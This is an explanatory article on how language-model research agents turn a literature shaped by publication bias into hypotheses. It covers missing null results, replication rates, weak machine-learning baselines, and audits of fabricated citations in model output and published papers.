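# How language models go wrong when they generate research hypotheses from a biased literature

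## How language models turn published papers into research hypotheses

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next words in a text by training on a very large body of writing, much of it scientific. Researchers now use these models to search and summarise the literature, propose hypotheses and rank them. Some systems also run the experiment and write the paper. These systems draw on the published record, which contains too few of the studies that looked for an effect and did not find one. They inherit this bias and can add mistakes of their own, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. The problem matters for science in general and for plans to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

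### What counts as a hypothesis

A hypothesis is a tentative explanation or prediction, worded so that a test could prove it false. Alkan, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery*, take this definition from the philosopher Karl Popper. Writers on AI and science often conflate hypotheses with several related notions, which Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) distinguish in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. A gap is a place where existing work falls short, for example because studies disagree or because nobody has tested something that everyone assumes. A research question asks what researchers want to find out, without committing them to an answer or a method. An idea, in their usage, is a proposed method or approach to answering the question.

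An invented example shows the differences. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug called tarvidol for high blood pressure, and someone wonders whether it might help with Parkinson's disease, which gradually takes away control of movement. The gap is that nobody has followed Parkinson's patients who take tarvidol. The research question is whether the drug affects how fast the disease advances. The hypothesis is that tarvidol slows the disease by reducing inflammation in the brain, so patients on it will lose less control of movement over two years than patients on a placebo. The proposed method is a two-year randomised trial.

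A hypothesis can also predict no effect. For example, a researcher might predict that tarvidol will make no difference because too little of it reaches the brain. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, call this a substantive null hypothesis. It differs from the formal null hypothesis of a significance test, which is a default assumption of no effect that most researchers hope their data will contradict.

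A finding about research ideas need not hold for hypotheses. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected "ideas" from AI systems, each containing a research question and a method, whereas Bao and colleagues collected hypotheses.

### The steps of a typical system

The first step is training, which happens long before anyone asks about tarvidol. The developer's software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the training text, which includes scientific papers. This produces a set of tendencies more than a collection of papers the model can look up. For example, some continuations become likelier than others after the words "tarvidol reduces". A claim repeated in many papers strongly affects these tendencies, while an experiment that nobody wrote up has no effect on them.

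Because this memory is imprecise and stops at some date, most systems add retrieval: they search a collection of papers and place the results in the model's input. Suppose a neuroscientist asks a system to find existing drugs that might slow Parkinson's disease. The system turns this request into queries, sends them to an index such as Semantic Scholar, and gets back perhaps forty abstracts. One reports that tarvidol lowers a marker of inflammation in mice. Several others link the same marker to the death of nerve cells in Parkinson's disease.

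The model then condenses the forty abstracts into a summary of what researchers know. It uses the summary to generate, say, twenty hypotheses, each with a rationale and a sketch of a test. One of them is "tarvidol slows Parkinson's disease". Nobody can afford twenty trials, so many systems use an LLM judge to choose among the hypotheses. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or rank ideas, papers or answers. The judge scores the twenty hypotheses for novelty, plausibility and feasibility, and the system keeps the top three. It is important to know how well such scores match expert opinion, because a hypothesis dropped at this stage will probably never be tested.

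The type of experiment depends on the field. In machine learning, the whole study can run on a computer, so the system writes the code and runs it. Testing Tarvidol requires cells, animals or patients, so the system can analyse existing health records or draft a protocol for people to carry out. Finally, the system writes a paper with figures and references, which in some systems another model reviews.

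A research agent is a language model set up to carry out several of these steps itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes systems handling only one stage of research, provided that the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action within that stage. A scientist who types one question after another into a chatbot is not using a research agent under either definition.

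### From fish oil to the AI Scientist

Researchers tried to get new hypotheses out of old papers decades before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that fish oil in the diet might help people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. He combined findings from two groups of articles, without doing an experiment. One group reported that the blood of Raynaud patients tends to be unusually viscous, and the other reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The two groups did not cite each other, and apparently no one had read them side by side.

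Swanson called the connection between the literatures on Raynaud's disease and fish oil "undiscovered public knowledge", and the search for such connections became a field called literature-based discovery. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) describes the field's basic pattern, the ABC model. If one literature links A to B, and a separate literature links B to C, then A may be linked to C. In open discovery, the searcher starts with only A (Raynaud's disease) and has to find both B (blood viscosity) and C (fish oil). In closed discovery, the searcher already suspects that A and C are linked and looks for the Bs that would explain why.

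A controlled trial with 32 patients followed. In a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson took an early abstract of the trial as support for the method. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), supported the hypothesis for only some of the patients. Fish oil delayed the onset of attacks in those with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not in those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease.

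Such a chain also holds only if every published link in it is real. If each of two links independently has a 70 per cent chance of being real, both are real about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The number of possible Bs also grows very quickly, and most of them are worthless. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) adds that measurement was a problem, because for three decades the field mostly tested new methods by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's own few examples. Working scientists took little notice. On Elicit's account, language models brought the ability to reason in ordinary language. The older programs produced pairs or chains of linked terms, while a language model can take in the context and constraints of a problem and word a hypothesis as a scientist would.

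The automation of experiments had meanwhile developed separately. Two decades ago, machines in the Robot Scientist project formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and interpreted the results. The project logged every hypothesis in a form that others could check. Ding and colleagues count it among the forerunners of today's agents.

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, combines the stages of machine learning research in one system. It first appeared in 2024, and *Nature* published an account of it in March 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In that account, the system builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. It searches Semantic Scholar and the web, and discards ideas that look too similar to existing work. Then it writes and runs code, in one version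 through a branching search that carries the best result of each stage into the next. It keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal and turns them into a paper. To find references, it queries Semantic Scholar over 20 rounds and writes a justification for each possible citation. An automated reviewer then produces five reviews and merges them into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

Google introduced its AI co-scientist, or Co-Scientist, in February 2025. It stops earlier in the process. A researcher states a goal in plain language, and the system returns ranked hypotheses and experimental protocols for people to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for a "scientist-in-the-loop", who can add ideas, set constraints or criticise the output as the system works.

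### How the designs differ

Systems differ mostly in what they do after drafting a hypothesis. The simplest ones give a model a single prompt with some papers attached and take the one hypothesis it returns, without revising it. The AI Scientist uses self-criticism, in which the model reviews and revises its own draft over several rounds. ResearchAgent divides the work into finding a problem, designing a method and planning an experiment, and has a model score each part.

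Debate uses several agents, which are instances of a language model with different instructions. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) argues that a single agent tends to confirm its own hypotheses because the model that proposed an idea has no incentive to refute it. In that system, an "innovator" proposes risky hypotheses, a "pragmatist" checks whether the available time and hardware would suffice, and a "contrarian" looks for weaknesses. Another component reduces the discussion to two to four falsifiable hypotheses. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes other designs in which a neutral referee settles the argument.

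Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses through a tournament. One agent generates them, another reviews them, and a ranking agent compares them in simulated scientific debates. Wins and losses determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a measure also used in chess. A 400-point lead means that the higher-rated side should win about ten times as often as it loses. A further agent rewrites promising hypotheses and returns them to the tournament, while another looks for patterns in why hypotheses win or lose. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the Elo rating is the system's own evaluation and is not based on independent ground truth. A rising rating therefore means that a language model judged later hypotheses to be better than earlier ones.

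When all the agents run on the same model, the contrarian was trained on the same papers as the innovator. Their debate may well expose a bad inference, but extra rounds won't reveal a failed experiment that nobody published, because it is missing from the training data they share.

By late 2026 there are many such systems, most of them in biomedicine. 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an overview in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, notes that *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin in May. The overview also covers Biomni, which plans laboratory experiments from start to finish, Kosmos, which analyses large datasets, and LabOS, which monitors bench work through smart glasses and warns when an experiment goes off course. In July, Hale (2026) reported the launch of Claude Science in *Anthropic launches "AI workbench" for scientists using Claude*. In November, Roberts,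 Abrams and colleagues (2026) presented the open-source system OpenScientist in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*. People still choose the questions and, in biology, do most of the bench work. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, judges that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine.

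### The file drawer, and where errors enter

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than studies without them. A null result, the failure to detect an expected effect, difference or relation, is hard to publish and dull to write up, and it may mean only that the study was too small. So scientists put it away and move on, which is why researchers speak of the "file drawer". How much this distorts the published record varies by field.

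Suppose that tarvidol has no effect on Parkinson's disease, and that 20 laboratories test it in mice. With the usual significance threshold of 5 per cent, about one of the 20 will see a difference by chance. Suppose that one laboratory sees a difference in the drug's favour and publishes it. Of the other 19, two publish their null results in minor journals and 17 publish nothing. A reader of the literature then finds one success and two failures, when the full count is one success and 19 failures.

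The 17 missing studies cause an error that the model inherits from the literature. A model that read every published paper and reported each one faithfully would still overrate tarvidol, as would a careful human reader. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, treats this inherited error as a reason to publish failures. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, also traces the problem to a stage before the model, since no system, however capable, can retrieve a null result that no database holds.

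Because the two failures were published, the system adds an error of its own if it omits them. Retrieval can miss them. Chauhan argues that a query worded like the hypothesis tends to resemble the abstracts that support it, while reports of failure may use other words or mention the null result only in the body of the paper. Even if the search returns them, the summary can leave them out or describe one success and two failures as "promising evidence". The model can also fabricate references, citing works that do not exist, when it writes a citation without looking it up. This happens mainly in the summary and the final paper.

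At the generation step, the model may cluster its proposals around familiar topics and seldom suggest that tarvidol has no effect. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learn this habit from a literature with few null findings, and that training may then further weaken their already rare reasoning about null results. The failure is therefore hard to attribute to the literature or the training alone. At the ranking step, the LLM judge can rate a fluent restatement as a new idea, or rank a confident claim above a well-supported one. At the experiment step, the code can have bugs or fail to test the stated hypothesis. Like human researchers, an agent may also analyse the same health records in 20 ways and report only the one analysis that worked, which creates a file-drawer problem within a single project.

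The last point at which bias enters, in Chauhan's account, is after the write-up. If the agent's paper on tarvidol goes online, the next system that searches for the drug will find two supporting studies instead of one, although no second laboratory has observed the effect.

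## Estimating how far the literature overstates success

In the invented tarvidol example, the drug did nothing and 20 laboratories tested it. Readers of real papers don't know whether a drug works or how many laboratories tested it. But they can estimate how often a whole field's positive results are right and roughly how many of its null results are missing. Anyone who plans to give a field's papers to a model should try to make these estimates first.

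### One thousand hypotheses

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, each predicting an effect, and 100 of them are true. The base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, is then 10 per cent. Each study has 80 per cent power, meaning that it has an 80 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result if its hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the chance is 5 per cent.

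The field then gets 80 positive results from its 100 true hypotheses and 45 from its 900 false ones. Of these 125 positive results, 80 are correct, which gives a positive predictive value of 64 per cent. More than a third of the positive findings are wrong, although nobody cheated and every study used the conventional threshold.

The other 875 tests give null results. If journals publish every positive result and one null result in ten, the literature will contain 125 positive results and about 88 null ones. So 59 per cent of published results are positive, against 12.5 per cent of the tests that researchers ran. Other values of power and base rate change the picture a good deal:

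| Base rate | Power | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value | Positive share of tests run | Positive share of published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 12.5% | 59% |
| 10% | 25% | 25 | 45 | 36% | 7% | 43% |
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 94% | 42.5% | 88% |
| 50% | 25% | 125 | 25 | 83% | 15% | 64% |
| 1% | 80% | 8 | about 50 | 14% | 6% | 38% |

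The last column is a poor guide to reliability. A field with a 10 per cent base rate and strong studies publishes 59 per cent positive results, and a field with a 50 per cent base rate and weak studies publishes 64 per cent. The two literatures would look similar, but 64 per cent of the positive results are right in the first field and 83 per cent in the second.

The publication filter hides the base rate in this example. It does not change the positive predictive value, because it removes only null results. Someone who reads that 59 per cent of hypotheses succeeded will expect the next one to have a fair chance, although nine in ten are false. A model that learns from the same papers may overestimate the chance of success in the same way.

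The 5 per cent false positive rate is also optimistic, because researchers who try several analyses and report the one that worked will get more false positives than the threshold allows. If the actual rate is 20 per cent, the 900 false hypotheses yield 180 positive results, and the positive predictive value falls from 64 to 31 per cent.

### How many null results are missing

Counting missing studies directly requires a list of studies drawn up before anyone knew the results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used such a list from TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments for researchers selected by competition. They traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Roughly 60 per cent of those with strong results were published, compared with 20 per cent of those with null results.

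Researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of the null results, so most of the loss happened before any journal was involved. Among the studies they wrote up, having a null result made no significant difference to whether the study was published, although that comparison included only about 17 null papers. Franco and colleagues also received detailed emails from 26 researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen had assumed that nobody would publish them, and nine had moved on to other projects. Two later published papers based on smaller convenience samples that supported their original hypotheses.

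That assumption is still common. In a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, 69 per cent of researchers who had not tried to publish a null result they thought worth sharing said they expected journals to reject it. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025) followed up later TESS experiments in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* and found that researchers still tend to leave null results unwritten, but substantially less than in the previous decade.

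The problem is probably worse elsewhere than in TESS, because TESS experiments passed peer review in advance, had adequate samples, and were run by researchers who had worked to get them funded. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites figures from De Vries and colleagues showing that 98 per cent of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48 per cent of negative ones.

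Most fields have no list like this, so researchers have to infer the missing studies from the published ones. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) did so for political science in *It must be very hard to publish null results*. They used a language model they had checked against expert coding to classify the abstracts of 39,820 statistical articles. They found that 94 per cent of the abstracts reported a significant result and fewer than 2 per cent reported only null results.

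They then calculated how many null results to expect, using an earlier estimate that average power in the discipline is 25 per cent and the generous assumption that three quarters of the hypotheses are true. On those numbers, 20 per cent of tests should be significant (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05) and 80 per cent null. If each study runs five independent tests, about a third of studies should find no significant results (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). For this to be consistent with the abstracts, only about 4 per cent of those studies can have been published with a null result in the abstract.

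Briggs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the share of hypotheses that are true, but across the plausible values they tried, significant results were ten to a hundred times more likely than null results to enter the record. Their figure reflects both unpublished studies and null results that authors leave out of the abstract and report only in the body of the paper. The distinction makes little practical difference to a system that retrieves abstracts, because it misses the null results either way.

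Another approach is to compare standard papers with registered reports. In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the method before the results exist, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results are. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results were positive in 96 per cent of the standard papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

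The 44 per cent allows a rough guess at the base rate of true hypotheses. If the registered reports had 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about half of their hypotheses were true. A field with that base rate would produce about 560 null results in every 1,000 tests. For 96 per cent of its published results to be positive, its journals would have to publish only about one null result in 30, unless authors also turned null results into positive ones through their choice of analysis.

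This guess assumes that both kinds of paper test similar hypotheses. They may not, because authors choose whether to write a registered report, and some may do so for ideas they doubt. Other comparisons have found smaller differences. *Preregistration in practice* cites one with 64 per cent positive results in preregistered papers against 79 per cent in ordinary ones, and another with 48 against 66 per cent. Both combined registered reports with studies whose authors had only filed a plan in advance, and journals can still reject those studies for null results. Poor quality does not seem to explain the extra null results. In a comparison that *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes, 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than standard papers on similar topics, and no less novel.

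### What happens when someone repeats the study

Finding out how many published claims are wrong requires repeating the studies, because counts of missing studies do not show this. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the repeats should have been statistically significant, but only 35 (36 per cent) were. The average effect was half its original size.

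Findings with stronger original evidence replicated much more often. The replication rate was 63 per cent for findings with an original p-value below 0.001 and 18 per cent for those with one above 0.04. A user deciding which of forty retrieved abstracts to trust can apply this if the abstracts report p-values.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) reached a higher figure in a much wider project, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals and got a significant result in the same direction for 55 per cent of the claims, or 49 per cent of the papers when each paper counts once. They also applied 13 definitions of success to the papers, which gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The highest rate comes from pooling the original data with the new data, which favours the original claim whenever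 publication bias inflated the original effect. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies within the new study's margin of error, a test that a real but exaggerated effect can fail.

Replication rates also vary within a field. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) found that animal experiments were less likely to replicate than other experiments, perhaps because their effects were smaller. A hypothesis that rests on one mouse study, such as the tarvidol hypothesis, therefore deserves extra caution.

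None of these rates is the share of claims that are true. Of the 125 positive results from the 1,000 hypotheses, 80 are correct. If the studies behind all 125 were repeated with the same 80 per cent power, about 64 of the 80 true findings would replicate, plus about two of the 45 false ones by chance. The replication rate would then be 53 per cent, although 64 per cent of the positive findings are true.

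With real data the difference may be larger, because replicators choose their sample size based on the published effect. The Open Science Collaboration's studies had 92 per cent power on average to detect effects as large as the originals. If the true effect is half as large, a study with that sample size has only about 39 per cent power and will usually miss it. The replication may also differ from the original in a way that affects the result. The Open Science Collaboration therefore concluded that it had not shown any of the effects to be true or false.

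### Weak baselines in machine learning

Much machine learning research makes little use of significance tests. A typical paper reports that a new method beats an existing one, called the baseline. Such a result can mislead, even if every number is accurate, when the researchers have picked a baseline that is easy to beat. This matters particularly for research agents because so much of their work is in machine learning.

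McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined one area of machine learning, the use of neural networks to solve the equations that describe fluids. They found 82 articles that compared the speed of such a method with a standard numerical solver's. Of these, 76 (93 per cent) reported that the new method outperformed the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 claims (79 per cent) relied on a weak baseline.

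McGreivy and Hakim looked for two faults in the comparisons. The first is comparing speeds at different levels of accuracy. A standard solver can run much faster if its user accepts a rougher answer, so timing a very precise solver against a less precise network proves little. The second is using an inefficient solver when a far better one exists. When they reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard solver did better in seven. In one of the remaining three, machine learning's thousandfold advantage shrank to sevenfold.

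They also measured how often articles leave out an unfavourable comparison. Specialists know that one popular technique, the physics-informed neural network, is slower than standard solvers at this task. In a random sample of 60 articles using it, 8 per cent reported the speed comparison in the abstract and 12 per cent reported it anywhere in the article. Among the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 80 per cent reported this in the abstract. If a language model summarised all 136 articles faithfully, its summary would suggest that machine learning is nearly always faster.

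McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, but not proof, of reporting bias. The reruns concentrated on highly cited articles with fairly simple equations, and the review covers only fluids, so the 79 per cent figure should not be generalized to the rest of machine learning. The same method can be used there, by finding the strongest existing baseline and checking that each paper compared against it on equal terms.

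### The null result gap and the amplification index

Chauhan defines the null result gap as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or that hold up when retested. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts the Open Science Collaboration's replication rate of 36 per cent from a positive rate of 92 per cent, which gives a gap of 0.56. The estimates are about 0.60 for drug discovery and about 0.35 for cancer biology.

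In the 1,000-hypothesis field, the gap widens as journals publish fewer null results, but the positive predictive value stays at 64 per cent. If journals publish everything, 12.5 per cent of results are positive and 10 per cent of hypotheses are true, so the gap is 0.025. If they publish one null result in ten, the gap is about 0.20. If they publish no null results, it is 0.36.

Although given to two decimal places, the values for the gap are reliable to an order of magnitude at best, which is how Chauhan presents them. The 92 per cent is an assumption in Chauhan's paper, and using the 97 per cent that the Open Science Collaboration observed would raise psychology's gap to 0.61. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of the claims in a sample of social science papers were significant, and subtracting their 49 per cent replication rate gives a gap of about 0.40. That figure ranges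 from 0.15 to 0.61 across their 13 definitions of successful replication. The definition of the gap also equates being true with replicating successfully, so every true effect that a replication misses widens the gap.

The amplification index is meant to measure how much an AI research system widens the gap. Chauhan assigns multipliers of 1.4 to the retrieval stage, 1.3 to generation and 1.2 to evaluation. Their product is about 2.18, which would mean that the system gives positive evidence roughly twice the weight it should.

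Chauhan chose these multipliers as cautious round numbers informed by related research, and nobody measured them on a working system. Some of that research doesn't support them well. The retrieval figure draws partly on the 40-point difference in publication rates that Franco and colleagues found, but that difference arises before retrieval, so the null result gap already includes it. The evaluation figure draws on the tendency of LLM judges to prefer longer answers and whichever answer comes first, but neither preference specifically favours positive results. The generation figure has a more relevant basis. In one study, language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26 to 73 per cent of their summaries, though an error rate can't be used directly as a multiplier.

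The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so no system can score below 1. A system that searched trial registries for null results might well reduce the bias, but its score could not show this. Chauhan repeats the calculation with smaller multipliers and gets 1.52 and 1.33, but still assumes amplification.

The paper also defines the index in two ways. The formal definition is the product of the three multipliers, which is 2.18. A few lines later, Chauhan uses the same symbol for that product multiplied by the gap, 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22. Chauhan correctly explains that neither number is a probability, but the 1.22 still has no clear meaning, because a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1.

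The remaining argument is qualitative. Chauhan ultimately rests the case on the idea that several small biases in the same direction add up. This is plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether each stage is biased towards positive results. Lee proposes one to test the model's inherited expectations. Researchers would give language models only what was known at the start of each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask for the probability of success, and compare the answers with the outcomes. Lee predicts that the models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed. The trials' results would need to have appeared after the models were trained, because otherwise the models might simply reproduce results from their training data.

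### Checks before using a literature

For a medical question, a user can start with a trial registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers list trials before they have results. The user could look up every trial of tarvidol in Parkinson's patients and see which ones ended without a publication. An unpublished trial may have found nothing, but it may also have run out of money or still be under analysis. The registry also will not list the 20 mouse experiments, because it covers clinical trials.

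Preregistration serves a similar purpose outside medicine, but less thoroughly. By the end of the period that Briggs and colleagues studied, nearly a third of statistical articles in the top three political science journals had a public plan, but only about 7 per cent did elsewhere. A plan also does not guarantee that null results appear. Of the preregistered articles, 6 per cent reported only null results in the abstract, which is more than three times the usual rate but far below what one would expect given the discipline's low statistical power.

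Registered reports give a better idea of how often a field's hypotheses succeed, because their results cannot affect whether they are published. But it is hard to find enough of them. Scheel and colleagues found 71 in all of psychology in late 2018, and a narrow topic may have none.

If a hypothesis depends heavily on one published claim, it is worth checking whether anyone has tried to replicate it. Both large replication projects have made their data public, but they cover few claims. Tyner and colleagues completed replications for 164 of the 1,500 papers they had marked as eligible, and cost and feasibility influenced which ones. They also repeated only positive findings, so their data cannot show how often a published null result is mistaken.

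When many studies have measured the same effect, a user can draw a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect size against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster together, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If the corner for small studies with weak or no effects is empty, such studies may be missing, and any average of the published effects will probably be too high. But small studies can also find larger effects for reasons unrelated to missing studies, such as enrolling sicker patients. Franco and colleagues add that the plot's shape can change with the measure of precision, and that the method assumes comparable outcomes across studies. The method also needs a fair number of studies, so it would be useless for tarvidol, which has only one success and two failures in print.

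## Finding sources and checking citations

The checks on a field's literature work only if the papers are real and address the right question. When a language model supplies the references, the user also has to check both of these conditions.

Suppose a summary states that tarvidol slows Parkinson's disease and cites a trial. In the worst case, the reference is fabricated. In a milder case, the paper exists but the reference has wrong details, such as another team's names or the wrong year. The reference can also be accurate but fail to support the claim, for example if the paper measured inflammation in mice and did not look at Parkinson's disease. Even a paper that does support the claim may be a poor choice if the model picked it because it is famous and left out two null results in minor journals.

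### Why models invent references

A model that writes a reference from memory predicts one likely piece of text after another: surnames that often appear in work on Parkinson's disease, a recent year, a title made of the field's usual words, a journal that publishes such papers. The reference to a famous paper occurs many times in the training text, so the most likely continuation is usually correct. For an obscure paper, the model may have learned only fragments, and it fills the gaps with fragments of other papers. The result is commonly called a *hallucinated citation*. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that the problem is unlikely to go away completely because it follows from how the models work.

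If this explanation is right, models should do worse where there is less training text, and they do. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references on 101 topics and looked up the 69,557 citations in three databases. The share with no confirmed match was 27 per cent in language processing and AI, whose papers are mostly free online, and 50 per cent in structural engineering, which relies on subscription journals. Requests for recent papers also produced more unconfirmed citations (74 per cent) than requests for foundational ones (55 per cent). In an earlier experiment on mental health that Naser describes, GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on major depression and 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

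The wording of the request probably matters too. Naser asked the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that can recall only five real papers must either list too few or make up three.

### An audit of ten models

Naser counted a citation as real if its title, authors and year closely matched a database record. The share of citations that failed this test ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the newer version of each company's small model, the failure rate fell from 45.3 to 11.4 per cent for OpenAI but rose from 48.8 to 56.8 per cent for Anthropic.

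These rates overstate fabrication. About 58 per cent of the failures were near matches, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 of them, it found that 71 were real works. Counting near matches as real lowers the overall rate from 42 to 17 per cent. But some prompts gave the model a list of candidate papers to choose from, which is much easier than recalling papers. This probably explains why the rates for recent and foundational papers are both higher than the overall rate. All ten models were small or mid-sized and worked without retrieval, so none of the figures applies to the strongest systems of late 2026.

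Naser also reports that the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that explicitly told them not to cite anything, and concludes that the request to cite causes the fabrication. Because the models were following an instruction, the result does not measure how often they invent references when the user has not mentioned citations.

The most useful finding is that a title is much more likely to have a match in the databases when more than one model gives it. Of the titles that only one of the ten models gave, 16.5 per cent had a match, compared with 87.4 per cent of those that two models gave and 95.6 per cent of those that three or more gave. Running the same prompt three times on a single model works almost as well, because an invented reference tends to change between runs while a well-memorised one recurs. Titles that came up once matched 28.6 per cent of the time,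 and those that came up at least twice matched 88.9 per cent of the time.

The 16.5 per cent figure covers only titles that a single model gave, so it understates a typical model's accuracy. Across all its citations, even the worst model was right 43 per cent of the time. Models that choose from the same supplied list will often agree, so the filter may work less well for references recalled from memory. The papers that several models can recall are probably well known, so a user who discards the rest will lose some real but obscure papers along with the fabrications.

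### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval largely removes the need to recall a reference. The system receives records from an index, and if its software copies the title, authors and identifier directly, the model has little chance to invent them. Naser expects lower fabrication rates from such systems but did not test any. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a small medical comparison, found that all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, were verifiable, whereas 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabricated. The tools differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to retrieval.

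A citation index may contain fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a nonexistent 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that Google Scholar lists and another paper cites. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. A research agent that accepts every record it retrieves will pass on the fabricated ones.

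Retrieval does much less to prevent unsupported citations, because the model still has to interpret each paper's findings. Suppose it has forty abstracts in its input and writes that tarvidol slows Parkinson's disease. The closest abstract is on inflammation in mice, so the model cites that paper. The reference is real, the link works and the topic fits, so a quick check would not reveal the problem. A cited paper may also mention the claim only as a hypothesis in its introduction, or cite another paper for it.

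Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than fabricated ones and harder to detect, but did not measure how common unsupported citations are. People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, mention an earlier analysis of computing education papers whose authors sometimes reported their sources' conclusions inaccurately.

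### A preference for famous papers

In Naser's audit, the papers that the models cited correctly had a median citation count of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the four fields. This comparison exaggerates the models' bias toward highly cited papers, because Naser had asked for "the most important and influential papers" or the most significant recent advances, and a good librarian would also have answered with highly cited work.

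Other evidence supports this. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) reports that when Algaba and colleagues (2025) had models generate reference lists, the models strongly favoured highly cited and recent papers, as well as shorter titles and prestigious venues. Zhao and colleagues looked for the same preference in published papers that contained references they could not trace. They compared the remaining, valid references with the reference lists of similar papers and found that the valid references leaned towards more productive and more highly cited authors. This result is only suggestive, since authors who paste in a model's references may have different reading habits from other authors.

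A cleaner test would give the same papers different invented citation counts, which would show how much fame matters when relevance stays the same. He did something similar for gender, giving four models lists of real references with invented author names that were clearly male or female. When the two groups were unequal in size, GPT-4o chose papers with male names more often. No model showed a preference when the groups were equal.

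This preference adds to the bias already in the literature. The two null results on tarvidol would have few citations, so a model that favours prominent papers would tend to leave them out. The preference may also steer later hypotheses towards topics that are already popular.

### How many published references are fabricated

The rates for model output do not apply to published papers, because authors and reviewers remove some of the bad references. Several teams have tried to count those that remain.

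In a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported auditing almost 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier. When the two did not match, the software searched for the cited work in four databases and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

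The software's precision was 91 per cent, so about one in eleven of the references it counted as fabricated probably exists. The team did not estimate its recall, the share of all fabricated references that it catches. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the audit left out about 28 million references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper may well have no identifier, so the true rate could be much higher. The audit also can't distinguish careless use of a language model from deliberate fraud, such as that by companies that sell fake papers.

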